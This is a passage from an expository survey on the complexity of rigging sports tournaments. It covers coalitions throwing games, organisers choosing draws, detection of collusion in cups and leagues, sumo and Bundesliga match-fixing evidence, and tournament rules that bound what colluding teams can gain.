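The chosen team is therefore certain to win the title only if no two players who could meet in the semi-final contradict each other. The coalition can arrange this exactly when some assignment of true and false values satisfies all the conditions. Because the results are random, every pair could meet in the semi-final, so all the choices have to be consistent. If every result were known in advance, only one pair could reach the semi-final, and the coalition would need to make only that pair consistent.

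In this construction, members who represent conditions may have to wait until the second round to lose. For a coalition that fixes its throws in advance, Chaudhary and colleagues use a different eight-player piece with three members, each due to beat one of the three alternatives in the first round. A member who throws the game lets that alternative through. Because all the choices now fall in the first round, the new construction proves that fixing the throws in advance is NP-hard, a question Mattei and colleagues had left open.

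### The polynomial hierarchy

For adaptive plans, Chaudhary and colleagues proved hardness for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that begins with NP. In an NP problem, the question is whether some choice works. On the next level, the question can be whether some choice works against every possible reply. Each further level adds another turn, so the question after that can be whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move that works.

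In an adaptive cup, the coalition chooses its first throws, chance decides the uncertain games, and the coalition then chooses more throws. To be certain of success, it needs a plan that works for every possible result. In the proof, coalition members set some variables, and games between t and f with even chances set the others. The pieces for different groups of variables start in different rounds, so members in later pieces can see the earlier results before they choose.

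Each extra turn in the logic problem delays the last choices by three rounds, which multiplies the number of entrants by eight. The cup stays manageable for any fixed number of turns but becomes exponentially large if the number of turns grows with the size of the logic problem. A lopsided bracket, in which some players enter much later than others, avoids these extra entrants. For such brackets the cup problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

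If P equalled NP, every problem in the hierarchy would be easy, but the adaptive problem might still be hard, because Chaudhary and colleagues proved that it is at least as hard as every level without proving that it belongs to any of them. They left open whether it is PSPACE-hard for balanced brackets. An adaptive plan probably has no short description that anyone could check quickly, since it may need instructions for exponentially many situations, most of which will never arise.

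The proofs are limited to whether the chosen team can be certain of the title. If a plan leaves one contradictory pair among many, that pair will rarely meet, and the chosen team will still have a very good chance. The proofs therefore do not rule out a fast method that gets close to the best chance. They also require a very large coalition, with a member for nearly every piece of the bracket.

### What a small coalition can still calculate

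For small coalitions, Chaudhary and colleagues give a method that finds the best adaptive plan in n^O(|C|) time, where n is the number of players and |C| the number of coalition members. This is polynomial for any fixed coalition size, but the exponent grows with that size.

The method follows only the paths through the bracket that members could take, which include at most |C| places in any round. Working back from the final, it goes through every possible line-up of players in those places and of the opponents they could face. For each case, it tries all 2^|C| combinations of throws and records the chosen team's best chance of winning the title. Other games involve no members, so they affect only the probability that each opponent gets through. With three members in a 16-player cup, a round has at most 16³ = 4,096 line-ups for the members' places, as many for their opponents, and eight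 combinations of throws.

The coalition can calculate its throws for the current round, wait for the results and calculate again, so it doesn't need to write out the whole plan. Calculating the throws for one round is still NP-hard for large coalitions, but the same method works for small ones.

A second bound depends on how much of the cup is unpredictable. Let x be the size of the smallest group of players that includes at least one player from every uncertain game. If all the uncertainty comes from two erratic players and every game between others has a sure winner, x is at most 2. For an ordinary balanced cup, the running time is then

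(|C| + x)^O(|C| + x) × n^O(1)

The exponent of n no longer depends on the size of the coalition. The number of games won by each coalition member and each player in the covering group determines all the other results. In a cup with 128 players, a player can win between zero and seven games, so with three members and two erratic players there are at most 8⁵ = 32,768 ways the whole cup can go.

The saving is large only if few players are unpredictable. If eight players are so closely matched that any of them could beat any other, the covering group must include at least seven of them, because any two left out would have an uncertain game between them. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest treating strong favourites as certain winners, which keeps the group small. A coalition that did this would ignore some possible upsets, and its plan might fail if one happened.

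The bound does not hold for lopsided brackets, where the problem is NP-hard even if every uncertain game involves at least one of the same two players. In a balanced cup with 128 players, a member plays at most seven games and so has few chances to choose who advances. In a lopsided bracket, one member can face a long line of opponents and choose which of them advances by losing to that player.

### Choosing the draw

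An organiser who wants a particular team to win has a different way to cheat. Nobody has to lose on purpose if the draw gives that team the right opponents. Williams illustrates this with four players. Player a beats b and c, player c beats b and d, and player d beats a and b. There are only three possible draws:

| First-round games | Finalists | Champion |
|---|---|---|
| a–b and c–d | a and c | a |
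| a–d and b–c | d and c | c |
| a–c and b–d | a and d | d |

Every player who can beat anybody can win the cup under some draw. An eight-player cup has 315 possible draws, and Aziz and colleagues calculate that Wimbledon, with 128 players, has about 2.3 × 10^177.

Deciding whether any draw makes a given team champion has been proved NP-complete, even when the organiser knows every result in advance. Earlier proofs needed uncertain games or a ban on certain pairings. By contrast, planning which games a coalition should lose in a cup with a fixed draw is computationally easy when results are certain.

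The two problems differ because a coalition works with a fixed bracket. An organiser has to divide the field so that the favourite can win one half and a team the favourite beats can win the other, then divide each half in the same way. The organiser cannot solve the parts separately, because a team placed in one part is unavailable elsewhere.

The proof by Aziz and colleagues turns this competition for places into a logic problem. The favourite can win only if a certain set of players all reach the fifth round, each from its own group of 16. Each variable has 18 players for 16 places, and the two left over, who must go elsewhere, show whether the variable is true or false. The groups for the conditions each have 14 players and two empty places. A condition's player can advance only against a leftover player that represents one of the condition's true alternatives. The organiser can fill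 all the groups correctly exactly when all the conditions can hold at once.

This result depends on the bracket being balanced. Williams describes a quick method for an organiser who can choose the bracket's shape as well as its seeding. A team can win under some shape if a chain of wins leads from it to every other team, for example if a beats b, b beats c and c beats d. Finding these chains takes time proportional to the size of the tournament graph. In a lopsided enough bracket, a team that beats only one opponent may go straight into the final against that opponent.

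Giving players a second chance does not make the draw easier to choose. Aziz and colleagues prove the double-elimination version NP-complete by adding as many strong newcomers as there were original entrants. The newcomers beat every original entrant, except that the best newcomer loses to the favourite. If the favourite lost once, it would have to beat another newcomer to win the title, and it cannot. It therefore has to win the winners' bracket, which brings back the original problem.

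Many individual draws are still easy to fix. Suksompong reviews several such cases in *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice*. A team is a king if, for every other team, it either beats that team or beats one that does. A king that beats at least half the field always has a winning draw, and organisers can find one in polynomial time. This threshold can't be lowered, since Williams gives an example in which a king with one win fewer cannot win under any draw. The problem is also manageable if all but a few results follow a ranking of the teams.

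For small fields, a direct calculation may be enough. The fastest general method that Suksompong describes takes about 2^n steps for n teams, multiplied by a polynomial in n. Ignoring the polynomial, that is about 65,000 steps for 16 teams, 4.3 billion for 32, and far too many to be practical for 128.

An organiser could also combine a favourable draw with bribes. A cup with 128 players has seven rounds, so seven bribes are enough under any draw, because the organiser can pay each of the favourite's opponents to lose. If the budget is smaller than the number of rounds by any fixed percentage, the problem is NP-hard again.

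### Draws between rounds

Russell and Walsh also asked what happens if organisers draw lots between rounds. They listed two problems whose difficulty was unknown in 2009: deciding whether a coalition can make its chosen team win however the draws turn out, and deciding whether at least one sequence of draws would let it succeed.

If any two remaining teams can be drawn against each other, it is easy to check whether a coalition can guarantee its chosen team the title under every draw. A team outside the coalition that beats the chosen team must be eliminated before any draw, because the draw could pair the two. If the first round is also drawn by lot, every team that beats the chosen team must therefore belong to the coalition. This condition is also sufficient, because coalition members can lose to the chosen team whenever they meet it.

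If the first round is already set, the coalition can check each game separately. The chosen team must win its game, either on merit or because its opponent belongs to the coalition and loses on purpose. Every other game must have a possible winner that would lose to the chosen team or belongs to the coalition.

Deciding whether some sequence of draws would produce the desired winner is NP-complete, even with no coalition. In that case the question is the same as the organiser's, because any sequence of draws corresponds to a bracket that the organiser could have chosen at the start. Aziz and colleagues showed that the organiser's problem is NP-complete.

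If the draw is random, a coalition will want to know how likely a favourable one is. Aziz and colleagues show that even approximating the number of winning draws to within a small percentage is hard, unless fast randomised methods exist for every problem in NP. But if the results are known and the list of throws is fixed, simulating 10,000 random draws will usually estimate the chosen team's chance to within about one percentage point. The difficulty is in telling a tiny chance from none, which matters little to a coalition that wants a good chance of success.

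Large coalitions in double-elimination cups were another open case in 2009. Chaudhary and colleagues report that Stanton and Williams found a polynomial-time method "under certain restrictions", which appears to be only a partial answer. In their review of related work, Chaudhary and colleagues mention no result for large coalitions under ranked reseeding. That problem is in NP because a proposed list of throws is quick to check there too, but Russell and Walsh gave neither a polynomial-time method nor a proof that it is NP-hard.

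## Detecting a coalition from the results

Investigators usually look for fixed matches in betting data. *Integrity at Stake* (2026) cites the monitoring company Sportradar, which flagged 721 suspicious football matches in 2024. But a coalition that wants to decide a title doesn't need to bet. Van Beek and Russell look for coalitions in the results of a finished competition, using the same calculation that a coalition would use to plan its throws. If a coalition throws as few games as it can, its members' surprising defeats should match a plan with the fewest throws, whereas honest upsets would match one only by chance.

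### Upsets and optimal plans

An upset is a game that the expected winner loses, and that team is said to cause it. Van Beek and Russell assume that organisers know the expected result of every possible game, perhaps from experts and past games between the teams, and so can identify every upset.

Before each round, a coalition can calculate the fewest throws that would make its chosen team champion, given the results so far and assuming all other games go as expected. If outsiders cause upsets, the coalition may have to change its plan. A set of teams is a strategic coalition if, in every round, the upsets its members cause are exactly the throws an optimal plan requires in that round. A strategic coalition is strategically optimal if no smaller group within it is also a strategic coalition.

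In the 16-team cup that t13 and t16 rig for t1, both coalition members must deliberately lose to t14, t13 in the first round and t16 in the second, so that t14 can eliminate the favourite, t9.

To check a suspected coalition, let aₖ be the fewest throws it needs before round k, uₖ the number of upsets its members cause in that round, and cₖ the fewest throws it still needs afterwards. The members have wasted nothing if

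aₖ = uₖ + cₖ

The calculation of cₖ includes the members' own upsets from round k but not outsiders' upsets, which the coalition could not have foreseen. For t13 and t16, the equation gives 2 = 1 + 1 in the first round and 1 = 1 + 0 in the second, so they pass.

The same two teams can also pass after changing their plan. Suppose t10 knocks out t9 in the first round, and t8 beats t7. The team they now have to stop is t11, which would beat t14 and t1 but lose to t16. If t16 still threw its second-round game to t14, t11 would win the cup. Instead, t16 should beat t14 and t11 and then throw the final to t1. The equation gives 1 = 0 + 1 in the second and third rounds and 1 = 1 + 0 in the final.

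Checking one suspected coalition takes O(m² log m) time, because the method repeats the m² calculation for each of the log₂ m rounds. Finding the suspects is harder. The search builds up possible coalitions from each part of the bracket and discards those that fail the check. Two facts narrow it:

- A team that unexpectedly lost to the champion must belong to every possible coalition, since otherwise the coalition could not have relied on that result.
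- If the champion would beat every team in some part of the bracket, no member can come from there. In the example, t1 would beat all of t2 to t8, so the search can ignore that half.

Van Beek and Russell left open whether a polynomial-time search exists, but described their own search as efficient for competitions of realistic size. In Russell's experiments, this search handled cups with 256 teams, twice the size of any known cup.

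### The method for round robins

For round robins, van Beek and Russell use a separate method, which covers only single round robins scored by wins.

If coalition members throw games only to the champion, the suspects are teams that were expected to beat the champion and won no games they were expected to lose. A member should lose to the champion on purpose if the champion is not yet on course for the title when they meet, and play honestly otherwise. The method rules out teams that did the opposite, then looks for groups of the size the champion needed among the remaining suspects.

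Members may also have to throw games to one another. In that case, any unexpected win by a member must have come against another member. A constraint solver finds the groups that meet this condition, and the network flow calculation then tests whether they threw more games than necessary. A member can still honestly lose to a weaker outsider, a possibility the cup method does not allow for.

### Experiments

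Russell writes that there are no real data on large-scale cheating by coalitions, so the experiments relied mainly on artificial competitions. For each size of cup, van Beek and Russell generated 1,000 competitions with only random upsets and 1,000 with both random upsets and matches thrown by a coalition. They based the chance of an upset on 25 years of American college basketball championships.

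The method flagged every rigged cup, but also many honest ones. When it found several possible coalitions, van Beek and Russell sorted them by a "surprise factor", which grows with the difference in rank between the teams in each upset.

| Teams | Honest cups flagged | True coalition ranked first | True coalition in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47% | 77.7% | 100% |
| 32 | 38% | 67.8% | 100% |
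| 64 | 29% | 61.3% | 99.9% |
| 128 | 21% | 49.1% | 98.4% |
| 256 | 13% | 31.7% | 87.0% |

The published accuracy figures imply that the method cleared 53 to 87 per cent of honest cups and flagged the other 13 to 47 per cent. The paper's text, however, gives the range cleared as 47 to 87 per cent.

The perfect detection rate may not carry over to real cups, because the artificial coalitions behaved exactly as the method assumes and the list of upsets was always correct. False alarms are a bigger problem in practice, because real rigging is presumably much rarer than in the experiment, where half the cups were rigged. If one 16-team cup in 100 were rigged and the error rates stayed the same, only about 2 per cent of the flagged cups would be rigged.

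False alarms are common because even one upset can look like a plan. If the favourite loses the final and everything else goes as expected, the results match an optimal plan by a coalition whose only member is the favourite. Van Beek and Russell argue that organisers can easily dismiss such cases, since they usually involve one strong team losing to another.

In large rigged cups, the method often finds many possible coalitions. It found no more than 20 in half of the rigged 256-team cups, but 4,515 in one. These coalitions overlap heavily, so the number of wrongly suspected teams is much smaller. In 95 per cent of rigged cups, these teams made up no more than about 6 per cent of the field. An investigator could review recordings of the suspected teams' games.

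The method worked better for round robins. In the experiment where teams threw matches only to the champion, it correctly classified 88.5 per cent of six-team leagues and over 97 per cent of leagues with ten or more teams. It usually found only one or two possible coalitions. However, in 37 per cent of the six-team leagues rigged this way, the results were consistent with a plan for more than one possible winner.

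Van Beek and Russell also examined 40 Grand Slam tennis tournaments from 2001 to 2010. They found a few small possible coalitions, all involving top players whose defeats helped the next-strongest player, and concluded that the evidence of manipulation was weak. But they counted a result as an upset only if the winner ranked at least eight places below the loser, so they would have missed a player who deliberately lost to someone ranked just below.

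### How a coalition could avoid detection

The method may miss a coalition that deliberately uses more throws than it needs. Suppose p has won its semi-final in a four-team cup, and x and y play each other in the other semi-final. In fair play x beats y, and both would beat p. If x and y both want p to win the cup, they need only one throw, with x beating y and then throwing the final. But they could use two, with x throwing the semi-final to y and y throwing the final to p.

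The method finds no coalition here. If x and y were both members, they would have used two throws where one was enough. If x were the only member, its loss to y would have left an honest opponent too strong for p. If y were the only member, it could not have expected to reach the final.

A thrown match that doesn't change who wins the title would not provide the same cover. If t5 also lost on purpose to t6 in the 16-team cup, t13 and t16 would still pass the check on their own.

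Organisers can relax the method by allowing up to l more throws than the minimum in each round. With l = 1, they could catch x and y but would also have to investigate more honest teams.

A coalition could also throw matches where a defeat would look ordinary. The suspicion scores it can use to plan a cup depend on how unexpected each defeat looks, and so does the surprise factor. Planning with these scores can therefore keep the surprise factor low. If a coalition chose losses to opponents of similar rank, it would appear low on the investigator's list.

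Mistakes about the expected results can hide a coalition too. If organisers wrongly believe that t14 was stronger than t13, the first throw in the 16-team cup does not count as an upset. A sensible coalition that is uncertain about the results might also throw an extra game in case of an unexpected result. Van Beek and Russell left planning and detection with uncertain results for future work.

Russell's most restrictive assumption for cups is that every upset caused by a coalition member is a throw. Russell argues that a member's honest defeat would probably ruin the plan, and the method only looks for plans that succeeded. Russell also assumes that a coalition forms before the competition and doesn't recruit later, when payments might attract more attention.

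### Sumo wrestlers who need one more win

In a single cup, it is hard to tell a deliberate defeat from an honest one. With thousands of contests, researchers can test whether competitors win unusually often when a win matters much more to them than to their opponents. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt (2002) applied this test to professional sumo in Japan.

Sumo wrestlers in the top divisions fight 15 bouts in a tournament. Eight wins guarantee a rise in the rankings, while seven lead to a fall. The eighth win is worth about 11 places and any other win about three. Duggan and Levitt estimate that each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year. On the last day, a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses has about $33,000 at stake, while an opponent who already has eight wins has about $9,000. Both would be better off if the opponent lost on purpose in return for a payment between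 these amounts.

The data covered more than 32,000 bouts and 281 wrestlers between January 1989 and January 2000. If wrestlers were evenly matched, 19.6 per cent would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual shares were 12.2 per cent with seven and 26.0 per cent with eight.

Duggan and Levitt compared bouts in which only one wrestler still needed wins to reach eight with other bouts, allowing for differences in ability. On the last day, the wrestler who needed the win was about 25 percentage points more likely to win than expected. The excess was about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12, with no clear effect on day 11. If rigging caused all of the last-day excess, half of those bouts were fixed, because the wrestler who needed the win would win all the fixed bouts and half of the honest ones, or 75 per cent in total.

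### Rigging or extra effort

A wrestler who badly needs a win may try harder. To distinguish extra effort from rigging, Duggan and Levitt looked at later meetings between the same two wrestlers. After a wrestler won a match he needed, his win rate against that opponent was about 10 percentage points lower in their next meeting than in their meetings before that win. By the meeting after that, it was back to normal. Wrestlers who lost a match they needed to win had no such drop.

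One would expect this if wrestlers repaid a thrown bout by throwing the next one. Extra effort in one tournament doesn't explain why the winner does badly against the same opponent in the next. The repayments covered only about two-thirds of the extra wins, so some wrestlers may also have paid cash, though Duggan and Levitt had no direct evidence of this.

Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met and only one needed the win, that wrestler's chance of winning was 26 percentage points higher than usual. Bouts involving a supposedly honest wrestler showed no significant effect. The excess also disappeared in three tournaments when the media were paying close attention to match-rigging, although three is a small sample.

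Some of the deals may have involved groups. Wrestlers train in stables, and when one stable's wrestlers did unusually well in these bouts against another stable, the other stable's wrestlers tended to do well in return. But the deals mainly helped wrestlers avoid a losing record rather than make a chosen wrestler champion, so van Beek and Russell's method, which starts from the winner of the competition, would probably miss them.

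### Later evidence from sumo

Dietl, Lang and Werner (2010), in *Corruption in Professional Sumo*, found that rigging declined after January 2000 but reappeared between 2003 and 2006. They linked this to changes in the extra value of the eighth win. Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, doubt this explanation because they don't think the importance of a winning record changed that much.

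Hori and Iwamoto studied 390,000 bouts from November 1988 to July 2012. They reproduced the original result, but the effect was generally less than half as large between March 2000 and January 2011. They found no sign of rigging in the lower divisions, where one win also makes a large difference to a wrestler's rank. Wrestlers there have little money to buy wins and rarely meet the same opponent in the next tournament, so they have few ways to compensate an opponent for throwing a bout. If extra effort explained the pattern in the top divisions, one would expect to see it in the lower divisions too.

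In February 2011, text messages that police had seized during a gambling investigation provided the first clear proof of rigging. The sumo association, which had always denied the problem, sanctioned 23 people. Hori and Iwamoto found that the sanctioned wrestlers had, on average, been more involved in rigging than other wrestlers, but could not show that the others were innocent. From May 2011 the effect was too small to detect, but that period covered only eight tournaments, and Hori and Iwamoto acknowledge that wrestlers may have become better at hiding their deals.

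In *Entangled vs. Separable Choice*, Kashaev, Plávala and Aguiar (2024) argue that some collusion would pass tests like Duggan and Levitt's, which look for a change in one wrestler's results when the other has more at stake. Suppose two players each face high or low stakes and decide whether to try hard. Each tries hard half the time, whatever the stakes, so neither player's record looks suspicious on its own. But the two always make the same choice unless both face high stakes, in which case they always make opposite choices.

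Two players who could not communicate about the stakes could not make their choices differ when both face high stakes and match in the other three cases, even if they had agreed on a plan beforehand. Any plan that makes their choices match in those three cases also makes them match when both face high stakes. Kashaev and colleagues therefore test all four cases together.

A test of 53 final-round matches at football's European Championship rejected the hypothesis that teams chose their effort separately, with a p-value of 0.015. This doesn't prove that any teams had a deal, since two teams that settled for a result without an agreement could also fail the test.

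### The Bundesliga scandal

The Bundesliga scandal took place near the end of the 1970–71 season, not in 1971–72 as Van Beek and Russell write. According to *Bundesliga-Skandal 1970/1971*, from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), clubs fixed or tried to fix 18 matches between 3 April and 5 June 1971. Ten of the league's 18 clubs were directly or indirectly involved, and 52 professional players received bans.

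The main aim was to avoid relegation. In April, Arminia Bielefeld paid Schalke's players 40,000 marks to lose, and won 1-0. On the last day of the season, Bielefeld won 1-0 at Hertha Berlin after paying the home players 250,000 marks. The win kept Bielefeld in the league, while Kickers Offenbach and Rot-Weiss Essen went down.

Offenbach had also offered Hertha's players money, but to beat Bielefeld. Fritz (2013), in *The Bundesliga Scandal*, reports that Bielefeld offered more, 15,000 marks per player. According to one of the players, the team voted nine to seven in the dressing room to take the money. On 6 June, the day after the season ended, Offenbach's president, Horst-Gregorio Canellas, exposed the scandal by playing guests at his fiftieth birthday party a recording of a telephone call with a Hertha player.

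Hertha had won every previous home game that season, so the defeat would have stood out as an upset. But even an expert with a complete list of upsets would have had trouble fitting the scandal to van Beek and Russell's model. Their method is designed to detect one coalition trying to choose the champion, whereas here rival clubs were bidding against each other to stay in the league. And Offenbach's offer was a bribe to win, which would not have produced a thrown game.

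Bielefeld and Offenbach lost their licences, but When Saturday Comes' *Kicker conspiracy* notes that the authorities annulled none of the 18 results. Rot-Weiss Essen, which was relegated while its rivals were buying wins, received no compensation.

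## Rules that limit what a colluding pair can gain

Two teams that want to fix the game between them have only one result to reverse, so they can easily check whether it would help by comparing the competition with and without the reversal. Organisers cannot make that comparison hard, but they can choose a rule for picking the champion that reduces what the pair gains. Researchers who study such rules assume that every team has played every other and that the rule picks a champion from the complete results, possibly partly at random.

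### No deterministic rule stops every pair

Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Selections from a Tournament*, call a rule pairwise nonmanipulable if no two teams can take the title from a third team and give it to one of themselves by reversing the result of their game. They proved that, with three or more teams, no deterministic rule both has this property and always gives the title to an unbeaten team whenever there is one.

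The proof uses a single set of results, in which a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and all three beat everybody else. Whichever team the rule picks, at least two of the three don't win. If those two reverse the result of their game, one of them becomes unbeaten and the rule has to make it champion. For example, if c was going to be champion, a can lose to b, which has then beaten everybody.

The impossibility no longer holds if organisers require only that each team can win under some set of results. Altman and colleagues built a monotone, pair-proof rule that meets this requirement for every number of teams except three. With four teams, a, b, c and d, the champion depends only on a's games against b and c. If a wins both, it is champion. If it loses to just one of them, that team is champion. If it loses to both, d is champion. Reversing the game between a and b moves the title either between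 a and b or between c and d, so the pair can't take it from another team. But b can beat all three opponents and still lose the title to d if c also beats a.

In *Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections*, Altman and Kleinberg (2010) describe another rule, which picks one game at random and makes its winner champion. With n teams, each win adds 2/(n(n − 1)) to a team's chance of the title. Throwing a game moves that amount from one member of the pair to the other, so their joint chance stays the same. But an unbeaten team becomes champion with probability only 2/n, or 10 per cent in a 20-team league. Altman and Kleinberg proved that no rule can guarantee an unbeaten team more than 2/n if it must also stop three teams from gaining by collusion. If it only has to stop pairs from gaining, the guarantee can be higher, but never more than two-thirds.

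### Why some pair can gain at least a third

Schneider and colleagues kept the requirement that an unbeaten team must win the title, known as Condorcet consistency, because they found it hard to imagine a sport without it. Among the rules that meet this requirement, they looked for the one that most tightly limits how much two teams can gain by fixing their game. They measured the gain as the increase in the pair's joint chance of winning the title.

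No rule can keep this gain below one-third. Suppose again that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and let p_a, p_b and p_c be their chances of the title in fair play. Adding the joint chances of the three possible pairs counts each team twice:

(p_a + p_b) + (p_b + p_c) + (p_c + p_a) = 2(p_a + p_b + p_c) ≤ 2

At least one pair must therefore have a joint chance of two-thirds or less of winning the title. If that pair reverses the result of its game, one of the two becomes unbeaten and is certain to win the title, so the pair's joint chance rises by at least one-third. The same argument holds if we add more teams that lose to all three.

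An ordinary league lets a pair gain far more than this limit. Suppose 19 teams are arranged in a ring and each beats the next nine, so all finish with nine wins. However the league breaks the tie, some pair of neighbours has a combined chance of at most 2/19 of winning the title. If the team that would have won their match loses on purpose, the other finishes alone at the top with ten wins. The pair's chance rises by at least 17/19, or about 89 percentage points, and this gain approaches 100 points as the league grows.

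### A bracket drawn at random

A cup with a random draw reaches the limit. Schneider and colleagues proved that, before the draw, no pair can expect to gain more than one-third by fixing the game between them, however many teams take part.

Their proof compares draws. Suppose that in one draw j would beat i and later lose to k, whereas i would win the title if j let it through. Fixing the game helps the pair in this draw. If k is the last opponent on j's route who could beat it, two other draws leave the pair with nothing to gain:

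- Swap the part of the bracket that contains k with the part that contains i. Now j meets k first and goes out before it reaches i.
- Swap k's part with j's part instead. If j still meets i, nobody who could beat j is left on its route, so it would win the title anyway.

With a few smaller swaps in the second case, no two original draws lead to the same replacement. There are therefore at least two harmless draws for every draw in which the pair gains, so the pair gains in at most a third of all draws.

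The limit applies only while the draw is unknown. For example, once a and b know that they meet first in the three-team cup, a deliberate loss by a raises their joint chance from zero to 100 per cent. Schneider and colleagues therefore advise publishing brackets late, since an early draw can triple what a pair stands to gain.

### Randomized Death Match

Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, introduced Randomized Death Match, another rule that reaches the limit, with a much shorter proof. The rule picks two of the remaining teams at random, eliminates the one that lost their game, and repeats until one team is left.

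With n teams there are n(n − 1)/2 games the rule could pick next. Only one of them is the game between the colluders u and v, and if the rule picks it, they gain at most 100 points. At least two other games would end the pair's hopes of gaining anything:

- If two or more games would eliminate u or v at the hands of outsiders, any of those games means that u and v never meet.
- If a single outsider w beats u but loses to v, and nobody else distinguishes between them, a game between w and u eliminates u. A game between w and v eliminates w, and afterwards u and v have the same results against everybody left, so it makes no difference to their joint chance which of them goes through.
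- If no outsider distinguishes between u and v, they have nothing to gain in the first place.

The harmful game is therefore at most half as likely as the harmless ones, which limits the gain to one-third.

For example, suppose that in a four-team league A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. The rule is equally likely to start with any of the six games. A and B each lose one game, so each goes out first with probability 1/6. C and D each lose two, so each goes out first with probability 2/6.

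| First team out | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | B beats C and D, and wins |
| B | 1/6 | A, C and D have beaten one another in a circle, so each has a 1/3 chance |
| C | 2/6 | A, B and D have beaten one another in a circle, so each has a 1/3 chance |
| D | 2/6 | A beats B and C, and wins |

A's chance of winning the title is 1/6 × 1/3 + 2/6 × 1/3 + 2/6 = 1/2. The same method gives B 5/18, D 1/6 and C 1/18. If D throws its game to A, A is unbeaten and certain of the title. The joint chance of A and D then rises from 2/3 to 1, a gain of exactly 1/3.

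### Larger coalitions

If k teams can fix all the games among themselves, some group of k can always raise its joint chance of winning by at least (k − 1)/(2k − 1). To show this, Schneider and colleagues extend the three-team circle to a ring of 2k − 1 teams, each of which beats the next k − 1. With five teams, for example, each loses to two others and can become unbeaten if those two lose to it on purpose. At least one such group of three has a joint chance of 3/5 or less in fair play. That group can therefore gain at least 2/5 by colluding.

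Nobody has found a rule that limits the gain of three colluders to 2/5. Atanas Dinev and Matthew Weinberg showed that three teams can gain up to 31/60 under Randomized Death Match. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) presents a rule that lowers this to 1/2 and still limits pairs to 1/3. This rule gives most of the probability to a few teams that matter most when a team is nearly unbeaten.

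As k grows, the lower bound approaches one-half, and Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule would match it for every k. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules: On Large Manipulating Sets and Cover-Consistence* (Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues, 2019) disproved this by showing that no Condorcet-consistent rule can limit coalitions of up to 939 teams to a gain of one-half. The same paper proved that some rule limits coalitions of every size to a gain of two-thirds, but the proof doesn't describe the rule explicitly, and the rule isn't monotone, so a single team might gain by losing.

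Mikšaník and colleagues gave the first explicit monotone rules with a limit below 100 per cent on the gain of a coalition of any given size, whatever the number of teams. The rules use a random bracket in which teams meet in groups of d instead of pairs. A team that beats the rest of its group advances, and if none does, one is drawn by lot. The guarantee is weak, since with groups of three it limits three colluders to a gain of about 85 per cent.

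### How many times the pair's chance grows

A limit of 33 percentage points still lets a pair with almost no chance of winning multiply that chance many times over. *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness* (Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang, 2025) therefore proposes measuring the factor by which a pair's joint chance grows. In the three-team circle, some pair can raise its joint chance from at most two-thirds to certainty, so no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee a factor below 3/2.

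Their example shows that a random bracket does not limit the factor by which a pair can multiply its chance of winning. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats a and d, and d beats a and b. If everyone plays honestly, neither a nor b wins under any of the three possible draws. If a throws its game to b, then b wins when the draw pairs a with b and c with d, because b then beats c in the final. The pair's joint chance rises from zero to one-third, which is within the limit on percentage points but is not a finite multiple of the original chance.

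Under Randomized Death Match, the same pair has a joint chance of 2/9 in fair play and 1/3 after the throw, an increase by a factor of exactly 3/2. Ding and colleagues proved in 2026 that the factor is never higher under this rule, so it is the best possible. Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang had reached a factor of 3.5 with a different rule, which doubles a team's score for each extra win and makes its chance of the title proportional to its score.

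The new proof is by induction on the number of teams. Suppose i throws its game to j. If Randomized Death Match first eliminates a team other than i or j, the bound already holds for the smaller competition that remains. The throw also creates one more way for i to go out first, which could break the bound only if i had lost exactly one game in fair play, to some team x. But if x goes out first, i is unbeaten in fair play against the remaining teams, so the pair would have won the title without cheating and gains nothing from the throw. This is enough to offset the effect on the bound of the extra way for i to go out.

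If a colluding pair can multiply its joint chance of winning by at most 3/2, it can also add at most one-third to that chance, because the increase is at most a third of the final chance, which cannot exceed one. Randomized Death Match is therefore the best possible on both measures.

### What the thrower gives up

Adding up two teams' chances of winning assumes that the loser cares as much about its partner's title as about its own. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024), in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, point out that this is rarely true in practice, because the winner may not share the prize as promised, organisers may punish the loser, and the loser's reputation may suffer.

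They describe these frictions with a number λ, which measures a team's selfishness. A team throws a game only if the pair's joint gain is more than λ times the chance of winning the title that the team gives up. If λ is 0, only the pair's total matters. If λ is infinite, no team gives up anything for its partner. Altman and Kleinberg had already found Condorcet-consistent rules that stop pairs of such teams from colluding.

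Ideally, a rule would deter pairs from colluding even when λ is small, but no Condorcet-consistent rule can do so when λ is below 1. In the three-team circle, if a throws its game to b, the pair gains all of c's chance of winning the competition, and a gives up its own. To deter this, the rule must satisfy p_c ≤ λp_a. Deterring the other two throws requires p_a ≤ λp_b and p_b ≤ λp_c. Since the three chances sum to one, adding these conditions gives 1 ≤ λ.

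Randomized Death Match does poorly here. In a 20-team version of the four-team league, A beats everybody except D, D beats nobody except A, and the rest beat every team ranked below them. A has a 90 per cent chance of the title and D about 0.5 per cent. By losing to A, D gives up about half a percentage point and A gains ten, so the joint gain is 18 times what D gives up. The ratio is the same under a rule that gives the title to an unbeaten team if there is one and otherwise picks a team at random, but there D would give up five percentage points for a joint gain of 90.

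With n teams, the ratio in this example is n − 2 under both rules. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue showed that all previously proposed rules need a λ that grows with the number of teams. They used a computer to find rules that work at λ = 1 for up to six teams, and conjectured that such a rule exists for any number of teams.

The rule in the 2025 paper by Pennock and colleagues counts both a team's number of wins and the strength of the teams it has beaten. D therefore gets credit for beating A, which it would lose by throwing the match. This was the first rule to work at a fixed λ (λ = 11) for any number of teams.

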